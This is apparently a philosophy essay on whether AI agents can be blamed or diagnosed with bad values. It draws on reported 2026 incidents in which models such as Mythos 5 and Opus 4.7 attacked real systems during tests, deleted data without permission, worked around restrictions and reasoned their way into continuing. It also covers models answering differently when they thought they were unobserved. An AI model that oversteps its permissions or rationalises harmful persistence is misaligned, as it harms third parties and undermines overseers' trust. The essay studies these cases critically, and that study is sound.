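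The September assessment attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is already doing. Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. An agent can have that tendency without being aware of any risk, so the word covers some of what we call negligence.

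The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Mythos 5 as following its instructions under the false premise that it was in a simulation, and defending that premise against contrary evidence. Most of the diagnosis depends on why it defended the premise. It might have found the premise convincing, or it might have held on to it because giving it up would have meant stopping.

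### Whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system

If a model can't tell a real server from an imitation, confusing the two isn't evidence about its values. To test whether Mythos 5 could tell them apart, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received during its run, one at a time and without the surrounding record. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated an output as a sign of the real internet only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. It described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%.

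Mythos 5 therefore had the ability, at least outside the run. But the two figures aren't fully comparable. The copies were asked directly, whereas the original model commented on only some outputs, without being asked. This explains little of the gap, because the original model called almost none of the outputs it classified real. It matters more that the copies hadn't seen the prompt. An agent whose operator has told it that it has no internet access has good reason to distrust a realistic-looking page, and such exercises often include realistic details.

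That reason should weaken as evidence builds up. Suppose the prompt justified 99% confidence that everything was simulated, and each new output was twice as likely to come from the real internet as from an imitation. After ten independent outputs, the real internet would be about ten times as probable as an imitation, by Bayes' theorem. The actual outputs weren't independent, since a thorough enough imitation would produce all of them. But Mythos 5 came across payment processors, email providers and many ordinary websites, and an exercise that faked them all would be very strange. Still, the model tended to conclude that the simulation was elaborate. When the security firms' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

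Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to publish the package, around its 70th action, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers. The figure stayed near 60% until about action 170, fell to about 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400, although the evidence continued to indicate that real systems might be affected. Lost information may explain some of the change, because the figure dropped when the model first condensed its record into a summary and jumped to about 40% when it did so again.

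The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to ordinary questions, but in 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note that no operator would see. When it admitted some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission and insisted that its environment was certainly simulated in 56% of these cases, and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1 or 2% when asked why it was proceeding, although the investigators had given it no new evidence.

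We shouldn't rely too heavily on any one of these answers, because Anthropic found that small changes in a question's wording changed the replies. It also describes the effect of privacy as modest, and it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Still, a model that was only reporting what the evidence showed would have had no reason to answer differently in private.

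### Whether the risk changed what it did

If Mythos 5 gave real people's losses much weight, it should have become more cautious as the risk to them became clearer. To test this, Anthropic reran the model from two early points in the record and added cues, such as real or fake certificate information, that made the system look more or less real. At the point where the model was about to commit to publishing, cues that the system was real increased how often the model wrote that its target might be real, from about 11% of reruns to 88%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, whichever cues it saw.

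Anthropic's conclusion that awareness of possible harm wasn't enough to deter Mythos 5 may be too strong. At the end of these reruns, the investigators asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It said that they would or might in 10% of reruns without added cues and in 17% with cues of reality, and the margins of error overlapped. The cues had made the model much more likely to write that the target might be real, but hardly more likely to say that someone might be harmed. When the investigators interrupted the original run at almost the same stage, the model acknowledged a possible effect far more often, so its answers presumably depended heavily on how they asked.

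When the investigators added a line stating explicitly that the server was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. An agent that gave no weight to outsiders' losses would have had no reason of its own to stop, although it might have stopped because it took the line as a hint about the rules. In terms of our earlier model of the skipped check, Mythos 5 behaved as if w was above zero but so low that only near-certain harm could outweigh finishing the task.

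In the same model, what can be inferred about an agent's concern for strangers depends heavily on its estimate of the risk. Suppose the harm to strangers would be 1,000 units, and the agent would lose 10 by abandoning the exercise. If it really put the chance of harm at 5%, going ahead implies that it counted strangers' losses at no more than a fifth of their size. If it put the chance at 1%, going ahead is compatible with full concern. Mythos 5 lowered its estimate under questioning, which made its conduct look more considerate but did not change the actual risk of the attack.

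Reminders had a large but short-lived effect. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 never stopped without a reminder. It stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 55% when it had taken one more turn since the reminder and 40% when it had taken three. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

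Momentum is a less sinister explanation than indifference, because a model may lose track of a limit without deciding to ignore it. But three turns is a tiny part of a run of nearly 1,900 actions, and a limit that loses its force that quickly can't have much influence on the model's choices. The reminder also tests the model's obedience rather than its concern.

Anthropic also used a tool that translates Mythos 5's internal activity into sentences to look for doubts that the model hadn't written down. In 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called its environment simulated, the tool's output suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive because the tool can invent details. In 4% of the answers in which the model called its actions harmless, the output included phrases about building a justification for continuing. Those phrases might reveal a hidden motive,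 or they might just describe an answer that did argue for continuing.

The reruns also have weaknesses. They begin from a record that already contains the model's earlier misconduct, which the model may simply continue, and edited text can't reproduce the original situation perfectly. Other AI models graded most of the results, and staff couldn't check every grade. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

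The evidence supports an unfavourable diagnosis of Mythos 5's values. It could recognise real systems, had ample evidence that it was dealing with them, and consistently erred towards continuing. It appears to give little weight to strangers' losses unless someone tells it explicitly that the strangers are real.

Training may be part of the cause. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on deliberately impossible tasks and was rewarded for accepting failure. The company chose the version without this practice because employees found it more usable, and now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. It later trained a new version on a wider range of such tasks, then scored the new version and the original for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The new version averaged about 2.8 and the original about 4.1.

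### How the other models differed

The research model at least tried to find out whether the internet was real. After its target shut down, it spent roughly 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) testing its surroundings and thinking about the results, then wrongly decided that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. Separate copies read 66% of the evidence from this stage as real, while the model itself had read only 31% that way. When Anthropic replayed the stage, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Its bias looks milder than Mythos 5's, but the comparison is rough because these figures cover only a period when it was actively debating the question.

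In July, Anthropic credited this model with stopping on its own once it realised that its target was real. When the model was rerun from the same point in September, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop looks lucky. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would still stop within 300 actions about 82% of the time. But if the same considerations kept it going each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The model never backed off when investigators replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and always did when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real.

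Anthropic also told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. The model then gave up in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. This is good evidence that pressure to finish had driven it to look for other targets. It's weaker evidence that the model cared about other people, because an agent that cared only about its own results would also give up on a hopeless task if there were no penalty. In reruns from the later point, where the model was debating whether the internet was real and strangers' systems were more obviously at stake, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

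The research model's values therefore look better than Mythos 5's, though not good. It seems to care whether its targets are real, but its drive to finish biases its judgment of whether they are. It was also more open about this bias. When the investigators suggested that it had been biased, all of its answers at least partly agreed, and 28% also concluded that the environment was real after all.

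Opus 4.7 already identified its target as real in 89% of its answers. In 75%, it claimed to have permission, on the grounds that it could reach the company from the exercise and that the names matched. When Anthropic added a record that showed a long-established business, the model acted against the company in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the record. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of those reruns involved only reading. A firm prohibition in the user's turn reduced it to zero.

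Opus 4.7 gives permission considerable weight once somebody mentions it, but it raised the question of ownership or permission unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns. An explicit rule might therefore be enough to make it much safer. But it's hard to regard its conduct as merely a failure of attention. When the investigators asked it to assign probabilities to different explanations, it gave an average of 25% to the company having nothing to do with the exercise. If it had acted on that estimate, the invented figures we used for Mythos 5 would imply that it gave strangers' losses at most a twenty-fifth of their full weight. It may never have formed the estimate until someone asked, in which case the problem is that it deleted a real person's account without considering whether it was allowed to.

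The early version of Opus 4.6 was the most willing to quit. It accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible, and tried to end it, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run. But it never questioned in its reasoning whether it had permission to attack the machines it found, and it considered that they might be unrelated to the exercise in only 1% of its reasoning. Anthropic has made only a limited assessment of this run. Based on what it has reported, this model wasn't determined to finish no matter what, but it failed to consider permission, as Opus 4.7 did.

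### The early warning that Mythos 5 reasoned away

Whether any of these models can deserve blame remains open. If they can, the most revealing moment is an early passage in Mythos 5's reasoning. Around its 82nd action, it reasoned that uploading its package would be a real attack if the network wasn't simulated, and that this would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic, it argued that it didn't recognise the authorities behind the security certificates, which were genuine, and that a system date in 2026 meant someone had staged the environment.

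Mythos 5 had the right moral principle, but the principle was conditional, so the model could know it was doing wrong only if it also believed the internet was real. If it had sincerely concluded that the internet was not real, it lacked that belief when it published the package some 1,300 actions later. Volitionists would therefore not blame it directly for publishing, and would look for an earlier wrong it had committed knowingly.

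The most obvious benighting acts or omissions are the model's reasoning itself and its failure to run any systematic test afterwards. But volitionists would blame the model for these only if it recognised that it was reasoning badly or that it ought to check, and nothing in its written reasoning shows that it did. Mythos 5 resembles Rosen's weak-willed person, who talks himself out of his better judgment, except that the log preserves the model's whole argument. For volitionists, the passage that looks worst for the model is also evidence that excuses it.

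The excuse may not hold, though. For about 90 actions after that passage, while the model was already trying to open the accounts it needed, it still acknowledged a possible real-world effect in around 60% of its answers. If that doubt was active when it acted, the model was preparing something it had called "NOT okay" while aware that the internet might be real. It could then be to blame for the attack because of those preparations. The answers can't establish that the doubt was active, because a question can prompt the thought it asks about.

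Under Rosen's strict version, the model would probably still be excused, because it would be blameworthy only if it believed that it should, all things considered, stop. Albuquerque's account of recklessness requires only that the agent was aware of a risk a reasonable observer would consider unjustified. It's hard to see how success in a practice exercise could justify a 5% chance of attacking strangers.

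Capacitarians would blame Mythos 5 more readily, because its copies recognised most of the evidence and it had more than a thousand actions in which to test its conclusion. They would still have to show that it could have noticed during the run, with its own earlier conclusions in front of it, and not just when shown the evidence in isolation.

Opus 4.7 was mistaken about whether it had permission, not about whether the systems were real. A volitionist would accept that as an excuse too, as long as the model sincerely assumed it had permission and hadn't knowingly avoided the question. It at first claimed permission in 75% of answers, but when the investigators asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had none. A capacitarian would say the model could have realized this on its own, though here too the investigators had raised the question first.

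The research model has a better excuse, because it investigated before acting and stopped when it accepted that its target was real. However, Anthropic found internal signs that, at one point, the model kept constructing reasons to continue after establishing that its internet access was real. The early version of Opus 4.6 had the least opportunity to avoid wrongdoing because its way out didn't work, but nothing forced it to attack anyone while it was stuck.

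On a strict volitionist view, the evidence doesn't establish blame for any of the four models, yet none of them gets a clean value diagnosis. Volitionist blame depends on what a model was aware of at particular moments of the original run, which investigators have to infer from its written reasoning, its answers to questions and its internal activity. The value diagnosis depends more on how the model's conduct changed in reruns where investigators edited the evidence, and those reruns can't establish what it had in mind the first time. The 79% figure matters to both capacitarian blame and the value diagnosis because it is evidence against inability.

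### What later investigations add

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found Mythos 5 attacking real people in one of its tests. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, so this case did not involve the mistake that Anthropic had first blamed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented users to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

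Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes Anthropic's reruns of this case with Mythos 5. The model began the attack in 83% of reruns, but in only 13% when its notes already included a warning that its actions could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, it stopped on its own in only 2% of reruns, or 5% when the investigators inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that three other models began the attack at comparable rates of between 0 and 13%, so Mythos 5 seems to have been unusually willing.

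AISI's own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that the attack rate didn't fall when AISI rewrote the model's summary to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. According to Kumari, the model also went ahead after AISI told it that its actions could cause harm. These results are hard to reconcile with the drop to 13% in Anthropic's reruns. Anthropic edited the record of the real incident, while AISI used simulated replications of its test, but it isn't clear whether that difference explains the gap.

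The model's faulty arguments in AISI's experiments also went in only one direction, since it never wrongly argued that a simulated target was real. Random mistakes would probably have gone both ways. The model may well have a general habit of assuming that everything is a simulation, because many of its training tasks were simulations, and this habit would also produce one-sided errors. But it can't explain why the model attacked in situations where it was disposed to say that real people would suffer.

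These results strengthen the unfavourable value diagnosis but do less to establish blame. From the same starting point, AISI's researchers either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful, so it had not just said that attacking was harmful in the reruns where it attacked. The results do show that this knowledge was available to it. That is enough for those who count stored beliefs as awareness, but not for a volitionist who requires the belief to be active at the time.

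The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October suggest that part of the problem extends beyond security tests, though they don't change the diagnosis of the earlier attacks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models submitting real forms, exploiting a software flaw and working around limits on access to data. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the company attributes most of this to "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. This is consistent with the research model's search for new targets. In September, Anthropic had thought that the misconduct in the attacks was unlikely to arise in ordinary use. Some of the October incidents, though much less serious, occurred while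 staff were using the models for ordinary work.

The October cases do not all involve the same fault. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted one form several times because it expected another confirmation page, which looks like an ordinary factual mistake. The same model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder while carrying out example tasks on random web pages. Anthropic provisionally believes the model was making up example content, not trying to deceive anyone. If so, the tip is weak evidence of dishonesty, but it suggests that the model gave little thought to whoever might read it.

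Anthropic has also engaged METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the four original incidents. The agreement, announced in September, runs for at least eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts and staff. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under an earlier arrangement and was based only on Anthropic's August risk report, so it can't confirm the diagnosis. AISI independently checked Mythos 5, but only in a separate incident. For the research model and the two Opus models, the diagnosis still rests on Anthropic's own work.

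## Whether bad values already make a system blameworthy

The diagnosis of Mythos 5 rested on the assumption that we can call a model's values bad without deciding whether it deserves blame. Attributionists, who hold agents responsible for whatever expresses their evaluative attitudes, reject this assumption. On their view, anyone who finds that an agent did harm because it cared too little about others has already found it blameworthy. If they are right, volitionists can't excuse the agent that deleted the measurements and still conclude that the deletion shows bad values.

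Robert Adams, an early defender of this position, thought it would be strange to say he didn't blame someone whose motives he believed to be thoroughly selfish. As Levy quotes him, "thinking poorly of a person in this way is a form of unspoken blame". T. M. Scanlon makes a similar point about a man who commits crimes because he places no value on other people's lives. Even if the man never had a real chance to become better, Scanlon thinks we could hardly have a clearer reason to call him a bad person who behaves wrongly.

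But not every bad feature invites blame. Smith recalls being mortified when she failed a hearing test at school, but the result showed only that her hearing was below standard, and nobody could reproach her for it. Attributionists need to explain why selfishness is different, since few people choose to be selfish. Scanlon answers that our attitudes are judgment-sensitive, which means that an ideally rational person would have them only when they judged that there was good enough reason to. You can ask me to justify my political views or my indifference to someone's pain, but it makes no sense to ask me to justify my height.

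Smith adds that when we criticize someone morally, we demand that they justify themselves. If someone calls me ugly, I may be hurt but have nothing to defend, whereas someone who calls me selfish is challenging how I weigh other people's interests and expects me to explain myself or admit fault. We often make such demands about things nobody chose, as when someone asks, "How could you have forgotten our anniversary?" Smith concludes that calling someone's attitude bad means saying that they have judged badly, which already implies that they are responsible and to blame.

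### Blame without a fair chance

Volitionists can excuse an agent that may have bad values only if blame requires a fair chance to have known better. Talbert (2013), in *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame*, argues that it doesn't. He returns to Mr. Potter, the ruthless banker in *It's a Wonderful Life*, who keeps $8,000 that George Bailey's uncle has mislaid and hopes that this will ruin George. Talbert agrees with Levy that, given Potter's values, we can't reasonably expect him to see anything wrong with this. But Potter acts deliberately, for reasons he accepts, and unlike a compulsive act, his act expresses the judgment that George's welfare is unimportant. Talbert thinks George can resent that judgment whether or not Potter could have reached a better one.

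Talbert argues that blame can be a protest. When George insists that his welfare matters, what he says is true even if Potter can't appreciate it. This answers the objection that blame is like advice given after the fact, as the philosopher Bernard Williams suggested, and that it is therefore pointless to tell Potter he ought to have acted differently, because he had no reason of his own to do so. Hieronymi (2004), in *The Force and Fairness of Blame*, also doubts that blame is unfair unless the wrongdoer could have done otherwise or helped to make herself the person she is.

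Talbert shows that George's complaint that he deserves better treatment can be true even if Potter had no fair chance to know better. But this doesn't establish that Potter deserves resentment, so Levy could accept the complaint and still deny that Potter is to blame.

The argument is also less useful in the case of the deleted folder than in Potter's, because Potter knew exactly what he was doing to George. Talbert accepts that people often have an excuse when they don't know what their act will do to others, because someone who doesn't foresee an injury hasn't judged that the injury is unimportant. He would probably blame an agent that knew whose measurements it was deleting and didn't care. If the agent never considered that the folder might belong to someone else, he would need some reason to think this was due to indifference before blaming it.

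### Levy's distinction between bad and blameworthy

Levy agrees that what people do can reveal bad attitudes, but he denies that merely noticing those attitudes amounts to blame. He distinguishes having a faulty character from being at fault. He points out that attributionists already accept this distinction in some cases, since they don't blame people for faults caused by a passing mental illness. He therefore thinks they should give an argument that the distinction doesn't apply more widely.

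One such argument is that responsibility must ultimately have some basis, and that character is the natural one. Levy would base it on choice instead. Nobody initially chooses to be able to understand moral reasons, but people who have this ability can still be responsible for their choices. He also thinks that choice explains some cases better than character does. Suppose one man takes a drug knowing that it will destroy his moral competence, and another takes it by accident. We would normally say that only the first man is responsible for his condition, although their characters may now be exactly alike. Levy admits that this isn't decisive, because an attributionist could deny that it ever makes sense to ask whether people are responsible for their characters.

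His best-known example is Phineas Gage, who was sober and hardworking until an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull. Afterwards he was dissolute and antisocial. On Scanlon's view, we can't attribute someone's new attitudes to them if brain damage has changed their character only temporarily, but we can if the change is permanent and they don't reject the attitudes. So on this view, Gage became responsible for his new character once it was clear the change would last. Levy thinks Gage became disagreeable but not blameworthy, because the injury had damaged his self-control and his sense of how to respond to other people.

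Levy imagines a neuroscientist who changes a man's character for the worse. On Scanlon's view, the man is to blame for what he does today if the change is permanent, but not if the neuroscientist soon reverses it. To reverse it, she needs the brain tissue stored in her fridge. Whether the man is to blame today could therefore depend on whether the fridge keeps working, which Levy thinks is absurd.

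Attributionists might reply that even a man in this position has attitudes that reason can, in principle, control. Levy answers that only actual control matters. If the steering wheel falls off a car, it doesn't help the driver that cars are controllable in principle. He adds that humans wouldn't become responsible for being short if we discovered that nearly all other intelligent species could change their height by changing their judgments.

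Levy responds to Smith's argument about justification by saying that demands for justification are forward-looking. When I ask you to defend a racist attitude or give it up, I draw your attention to a flaw and, if I do it well, to the strong reasons against racism. You then have the knowledge you need to control the attitude, and you can be to blame if you keep it. It doesn't follow that you were to blame before I said anything.

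Levy also argues that an apology doesn't always admit responsibility. If I step on your foot on a crowded train, I could confess that I did it for fun and ask for your forgiveness, which you may refuse. Far more often, I would say, "Sorry, I didn't see you there," to tell you that I'm not responsible. Levy thinks that when Smith forgot her friend's birthday, she owed her friend reassurance, not a confession, unless we could reasonably have expected her to do something beforehand that would have made her more likely to remember.

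Smith replied in 2008 that friends can reasonably expect her to remember their birthdays, not just to take steps that make remembering more likely. If she forgot those steps too, Levy would have to ask whether she could have done something earlier to remember them, and so on. This objection may not trouble volitionists much, since their own regress argument already leads back through earlier acts.

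Rosen gives an example of someone who seems to have bad attitudes without being blameworthy. A father in 1952 saves money to send his sons to college but does nothing comparable for his daughters, because he takes it for granted that girls have no such claim. Rosen agrees that the father acts unfairly and that the quality of his will is at fault. But he thinks it is unreasonable to blame the father, who would have needed extraordinary insight to see through what everyone around him believed. Zimmerman's version of the regress argument also allows us to judge someone's character unfair or callous without blaming them, because it requires a knowing wrong for culpability but not for that judgment of character.

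### Smith on bad agents

In her 2008 reply, Smith accepts that we can call some things bad without blaming them. We may call a dog vicious and keep away from it, but we don't think it has judged that we lack moral value. She denies that we can normally take this attitude towards an adult whose actions express cruel judgments. If we say that his judgments are bad but that he isn't responsible for them, we treat him as someone to manage or train rather than reason with. She finds this patronising and disrespectful, and thinks we should hardly ever do it.

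The hardest case for Smith is someone like Robert Alton Harris, a murderer who suffered horrific abuse as a child. She argues that even if the abuse made Harris cruel and he wasn't responsible for becoming so, he was still responsible for the judgment his cruelty expressed, that other people's lives didn't matter. She adds that he may deserve less severe criticism than someone with a kinder upbringing, because his past made it harder for him to appreciate other people's claims.

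Many people seem to agree that a bad upbringing reduces blame without removing it. In *Good Selves, True Selves*, Faraci and Shoemaker asked people how blameworthy a racist named Tom was for spitting on a black man who had fallen over. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer was 6.68 if Tom's upbringing had taught him to respect everyone and 5.4 if he had grown up in isolation among people who taught him racism. The comparison isn't perfect, since only the Tom with the good upbringing had rejected what he was taught. The survey also doesn't show whether the respondents were right to blame him.

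Smith's point about respect doesn't help us much with AI. Even if excusing a person is patronising, it doesn't follow that the person deserves resentment. And developers already manage and train AI systems, which doesn't obviously insult anyone. An attributionist who wants to blame a careless agent has to rely on the claim that the agent's conduct expresses judgments it can answer for.

### Values that come from training

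Levy's view would not excuse everything a model does, although the model doesn't choose its training and so may seem to have the same excuse as the neuroscientist's victim. The model wouldn't be to blame for the values that training gave it, but it could be to blame for its choices, just as people can be although they never chose their ability to choose. If the model knew that deleting the measurements was wrong and could have left them alone, the training that made it selfish would explain the deletion without excusing it. Rosen might still excuse the model, as he excused Bonnie after the virus made her selfish.

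The fridge story has a close counterpart in software, because a developer can save a version of a model and restore it later. Suppose further training makes a considerate model indifferent to other people's data, and on Monday it deletes a folder. Under Scanlon's rule about permanent changes, whether the model was to blame on Monday could depend on whether the developer restored the earlier version on Tuesday, which would be just as absurd. An attributionist could avoid this by dropping the rule and considering only the values the model acted on that Monday.

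Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, takes this approach. In an example he takes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean has brainwashers give Beth, a philosopher who publishes too little, the values of her productive colleague Ann. Talbert imagines that Beth's new ambition leads her to injure Ann in order to hold back Ann's research. Beth weighs Ann's interests against her own and acts on her conclusion, so she isn't a puppet. He argues that telling Ann not to blame Beth would mean asking her to treat a deliberate injury like an accident or an attack by a wild animal. He also finds it implausible that Beth could live for ten years with her new values and never do anything that deserved praise or blame.

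In *Answerability, Blameworthiness, and History*, Miller uses a similar example to argue for the opposite conclusion. Jason devotes his life to charity until neuroscientists replace his values overnight. He wakes up believing that the world would be better without weak people, and for a year no argument or experience can change his mind. Smith had said that an attitude planted by a scientist wouldn't really belong to the person, because it would be detached from their other judgments. But Jason's hostility fits his other judgments, since the neuroscientists removed any that conflicted with it. Smith's account therefore implies he is to blame for it. Miller thinks Jason can answer for his new values but isn't to blame for them, and still wouldn't be if they lasted fifteen years.

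Training resembles what happened to Jason in that it can shape a whole set of values that fit together. Many models also can't revise their own values after release. But Jason lost his earlier character, whereas a newly trained model may have had no earlier values to lose. Some of our reluctance to blame Jason probably comes from sympathy for the kind man he used to be. The philosopher Michael McKenna suggests that we may also be reluctant because blaming manipulated people can seem to overlook the serious wrong done to them. It's much less clear that a developer wrongs a model by giving it its first values.

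Harry Frankfurt would blame people even after a manipulator had given them a new character. He points out that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. If getting our values from outside were an excuse, nobody would be to blame for acting on the values they grew up with. So the training behind a model's values seems to explain its conduct but not excuse it. A better excuse would be that the model can't reconsider its values, which depends on what it can do now rather than on where the values came from.

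### Whether a model can answer for what it did

Smith thinks it makes no sense to demand a justification from a dog, because a dog can't recognise, assess and respond to reasons. A language model can at least produce a justification, and the agent will probably explain, apologise or argue if the researcher asks why it deleted the folder. But for the demand to make sense on Smith's account, the agent's low regard for other people's data must also depend on its judgments about reasons, so that it would care more if those judgments changed.

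The investigation of the 2026 attacks gave mixed evidence on whether models meet this condition. Opus 4.7 withdrew its claim to have permission when investigators challenged it, while Mythos 5 defended its conduct far more often than it stopped.

Even an admission isn't strong evidence, because a model may agree with whoever challenges it. To test for this, the researcher could also challenge the agent about a deletion that was proper. If the agent responds to reasons, it should defend the proper deletion, admit that the other was careless, and take more care with the next folder. If it apologises for both, it is probably reacting to the researcher's disapproval.

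Even a real change of mind might not last if the agent keeps no memory between jobs, because the copy that starts work tomorrow won't know what the researcher said today. The agent could still answer for itself, since a person with severe amnesia can still defend or give up their current views. But to change the model's values permanently, the developer would have to retrain it, which looks more like managing the model than reasoning with it.

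A model's stated values may also conflict with its conduct. Suppose an agent says that other people's data matters but skips the ownership check to finish quickly. We might wonder whether the skipped check expresses what the agent is like. In *Attributability, Weakness of Will, and the Importance of Just Having the Capacity*, Strabbing discusses a squash player who loses badly and smashes his opponent in the face, although he sees no value in doing so. Strabbing argues that we can rightly call him hot-headed because he could have controlled himself. By the same reasoning, good principles don't excuse an agent that could have acted on them, but they might if something had prevented them from influencing its choice.

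Levy could accept that a model can answer for itself and still deny that it was to blame before anyone asked. The folder's owner may not have figured in the agent's processing until the researcher asked about the deletion. If the agent then deletes another folder without checking, it could deserve blame for that, but not necessarily for the original deletion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly every philosopher who writes about this topic takes blame to be a response to what someone is like or has done, not a way to bring about good consequences. So even if a model reliably improves when people challenge it, this alone doesn't show that it deserved blame.

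### How much depends on the word "blame"

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as blame. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen described a colleague who claimed to reject moral responsibility but who, on learning that someone had stolen his books, said, "That was a shoddy thing to do." Van Inwagen thought this remark contradicted the colleague's theory. Watson disagreed, arguing that the colleague could judge that the thief had behaved badly and still reject the practice of holding people to account. Smith sees little room for this middle position. She thinks that if the colleague was condemning the thief, he was morally blaming him, and if he wasn't, he was only grading the thief's conduct, as one might grade a poorly made product.

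The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that we should only grade people's moral qualities, as calmly as we grade their mathematical talent. He called an unfavorable grade "dispraise." For Smart, blame is simply dispraise of things that dispraise can influence, which is why we blame a lazy boy for not doing his homework but not a stupid one. Smith objects that this leaves out what makes moral blame serious, but Smart's account describes value diagnosis quite well. A developer can record that a model gives too little weight to other people's losses, and try to correct this in training, without resenting the model or asking it to justify itself.

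If "blame" means any poor opinion of someone's motives, as it does for Adams, a volitionist who finds that the agent cares too little about other people's data already blames it. Levy could accept this use of the word, because he would still deny that the agent deserves resentment. Attributionists and volitionists also agree that blameworthiness alone does not justify a penalty. Scanlon accepts that before we impose a penalty, we must consider whether the person could have avoided it. Smith holds that punishing someone, or even openly blaming them, raises moral questions beyond whether they are blameworthy.

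Even without the word "blameworthy", attributionists and volitionists would disagree about whether the team that lost its measurements could justifiably resent the agent. Suppose the agent overlooked the folder's owner because it gave other people too little weight, but it never knowingly did anything wrong. Attributionists think an agent can be to blame for an act done in ignorance even if it isn't to blame for the ignorance. If this agent can answer for its judgments, they would say that its values are bad and that it deserves resentment. Volitionists would agree that its values are bad but say that resentment is unjustified.

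Levy is right that diagnosing a system's bad values and blaming it are different judgments. We can coherently say that a system gives people too little weight and then ask whether it is the kind of thing that could deserve resentment. Attributionists may still be right to resent an agent with bad values, but they need a reason beyond its having them. Their position also makes blame depend on an accurate value diagnosis. If a later test showed that the agent had cared about the other team's data and had just made a slip, attributionists would have to withdraw their blame, which volitionists would never have assigned.

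## Whether an unaware lapse says anything about values

Levy can excuse the agent that deleted the measurements and still hold that its values are bad. But he needs evidence that they are bad, and the deletion may not provide any. The agent had no idea that the folder might belong to somebody, so its regard for other people, good or bad, may have played no part in what it did. Attributionists say that a volitionist can't diagnose bad values without blaming the agent. According to this second objection, he can't diagnose them at all, because the ignorance that excuses the agent also prevents him from inferring its values from what it did.

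Levy's own work supports the objection. In his 2005 paper distinguishing bad agents from blameworthy ones, he also writes that "we cannot infer ill will from ignorance". He is answering Scanlon, who thinks that psychopaths flout other people's moral claims when they hurt them. Levy replies, following Watson, that nobody can flout a claim they don't grasp. Suppose that plants can suffer, and that this is a moral reason not to tread on them. Most of us would then have done a great deal of harm on country walks, but we wouldn't have dismissed the plants' interests, and our walks wouldn't show that we bear them ill will.

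Yet at the end of the same paper, Levy agrees with Smith that our lapses often reveal our commitments. The two statements are compatible if ill will is an attitude towards a claim that a person has at least noticed, while commitments include how much weight the person gives something in practice. The walker isn't hostile to plants but gives them no weight. Today's walk therefore helps predict whether the walker will tread on flowers tomorrow, but not what the walker would do after finding out that flowers suffer.

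### What awareness adds

Levy's later work explains why an unaware act might not express an agent's values. Levy (2013), in *The importance of awareness*, identifies a person's values with attitudes they are conscious of, and argues that only actions settled by conscious deliberation express where the person stands. Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy’s Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, sets out the fuller argument of Levy's 2014 book, which relies on global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain broadcasts conscious information to many systems at once, whereas unconscious information reaches only a few. Levy concludes that people must be conscious of a fact to check it against their beliefs, goals and values as a whole.

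One of Levy's examples is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's house one night in 1987, choked his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. Parks said he had been sleepwalking, and the court acquitted him. If he was asleep, he didn't know that he was stabbing an innocent person or that she was begging him to stop, so he couldn't weigh those facts against his concerns and commitments. Levy therefore thinks the killing didn't express them.

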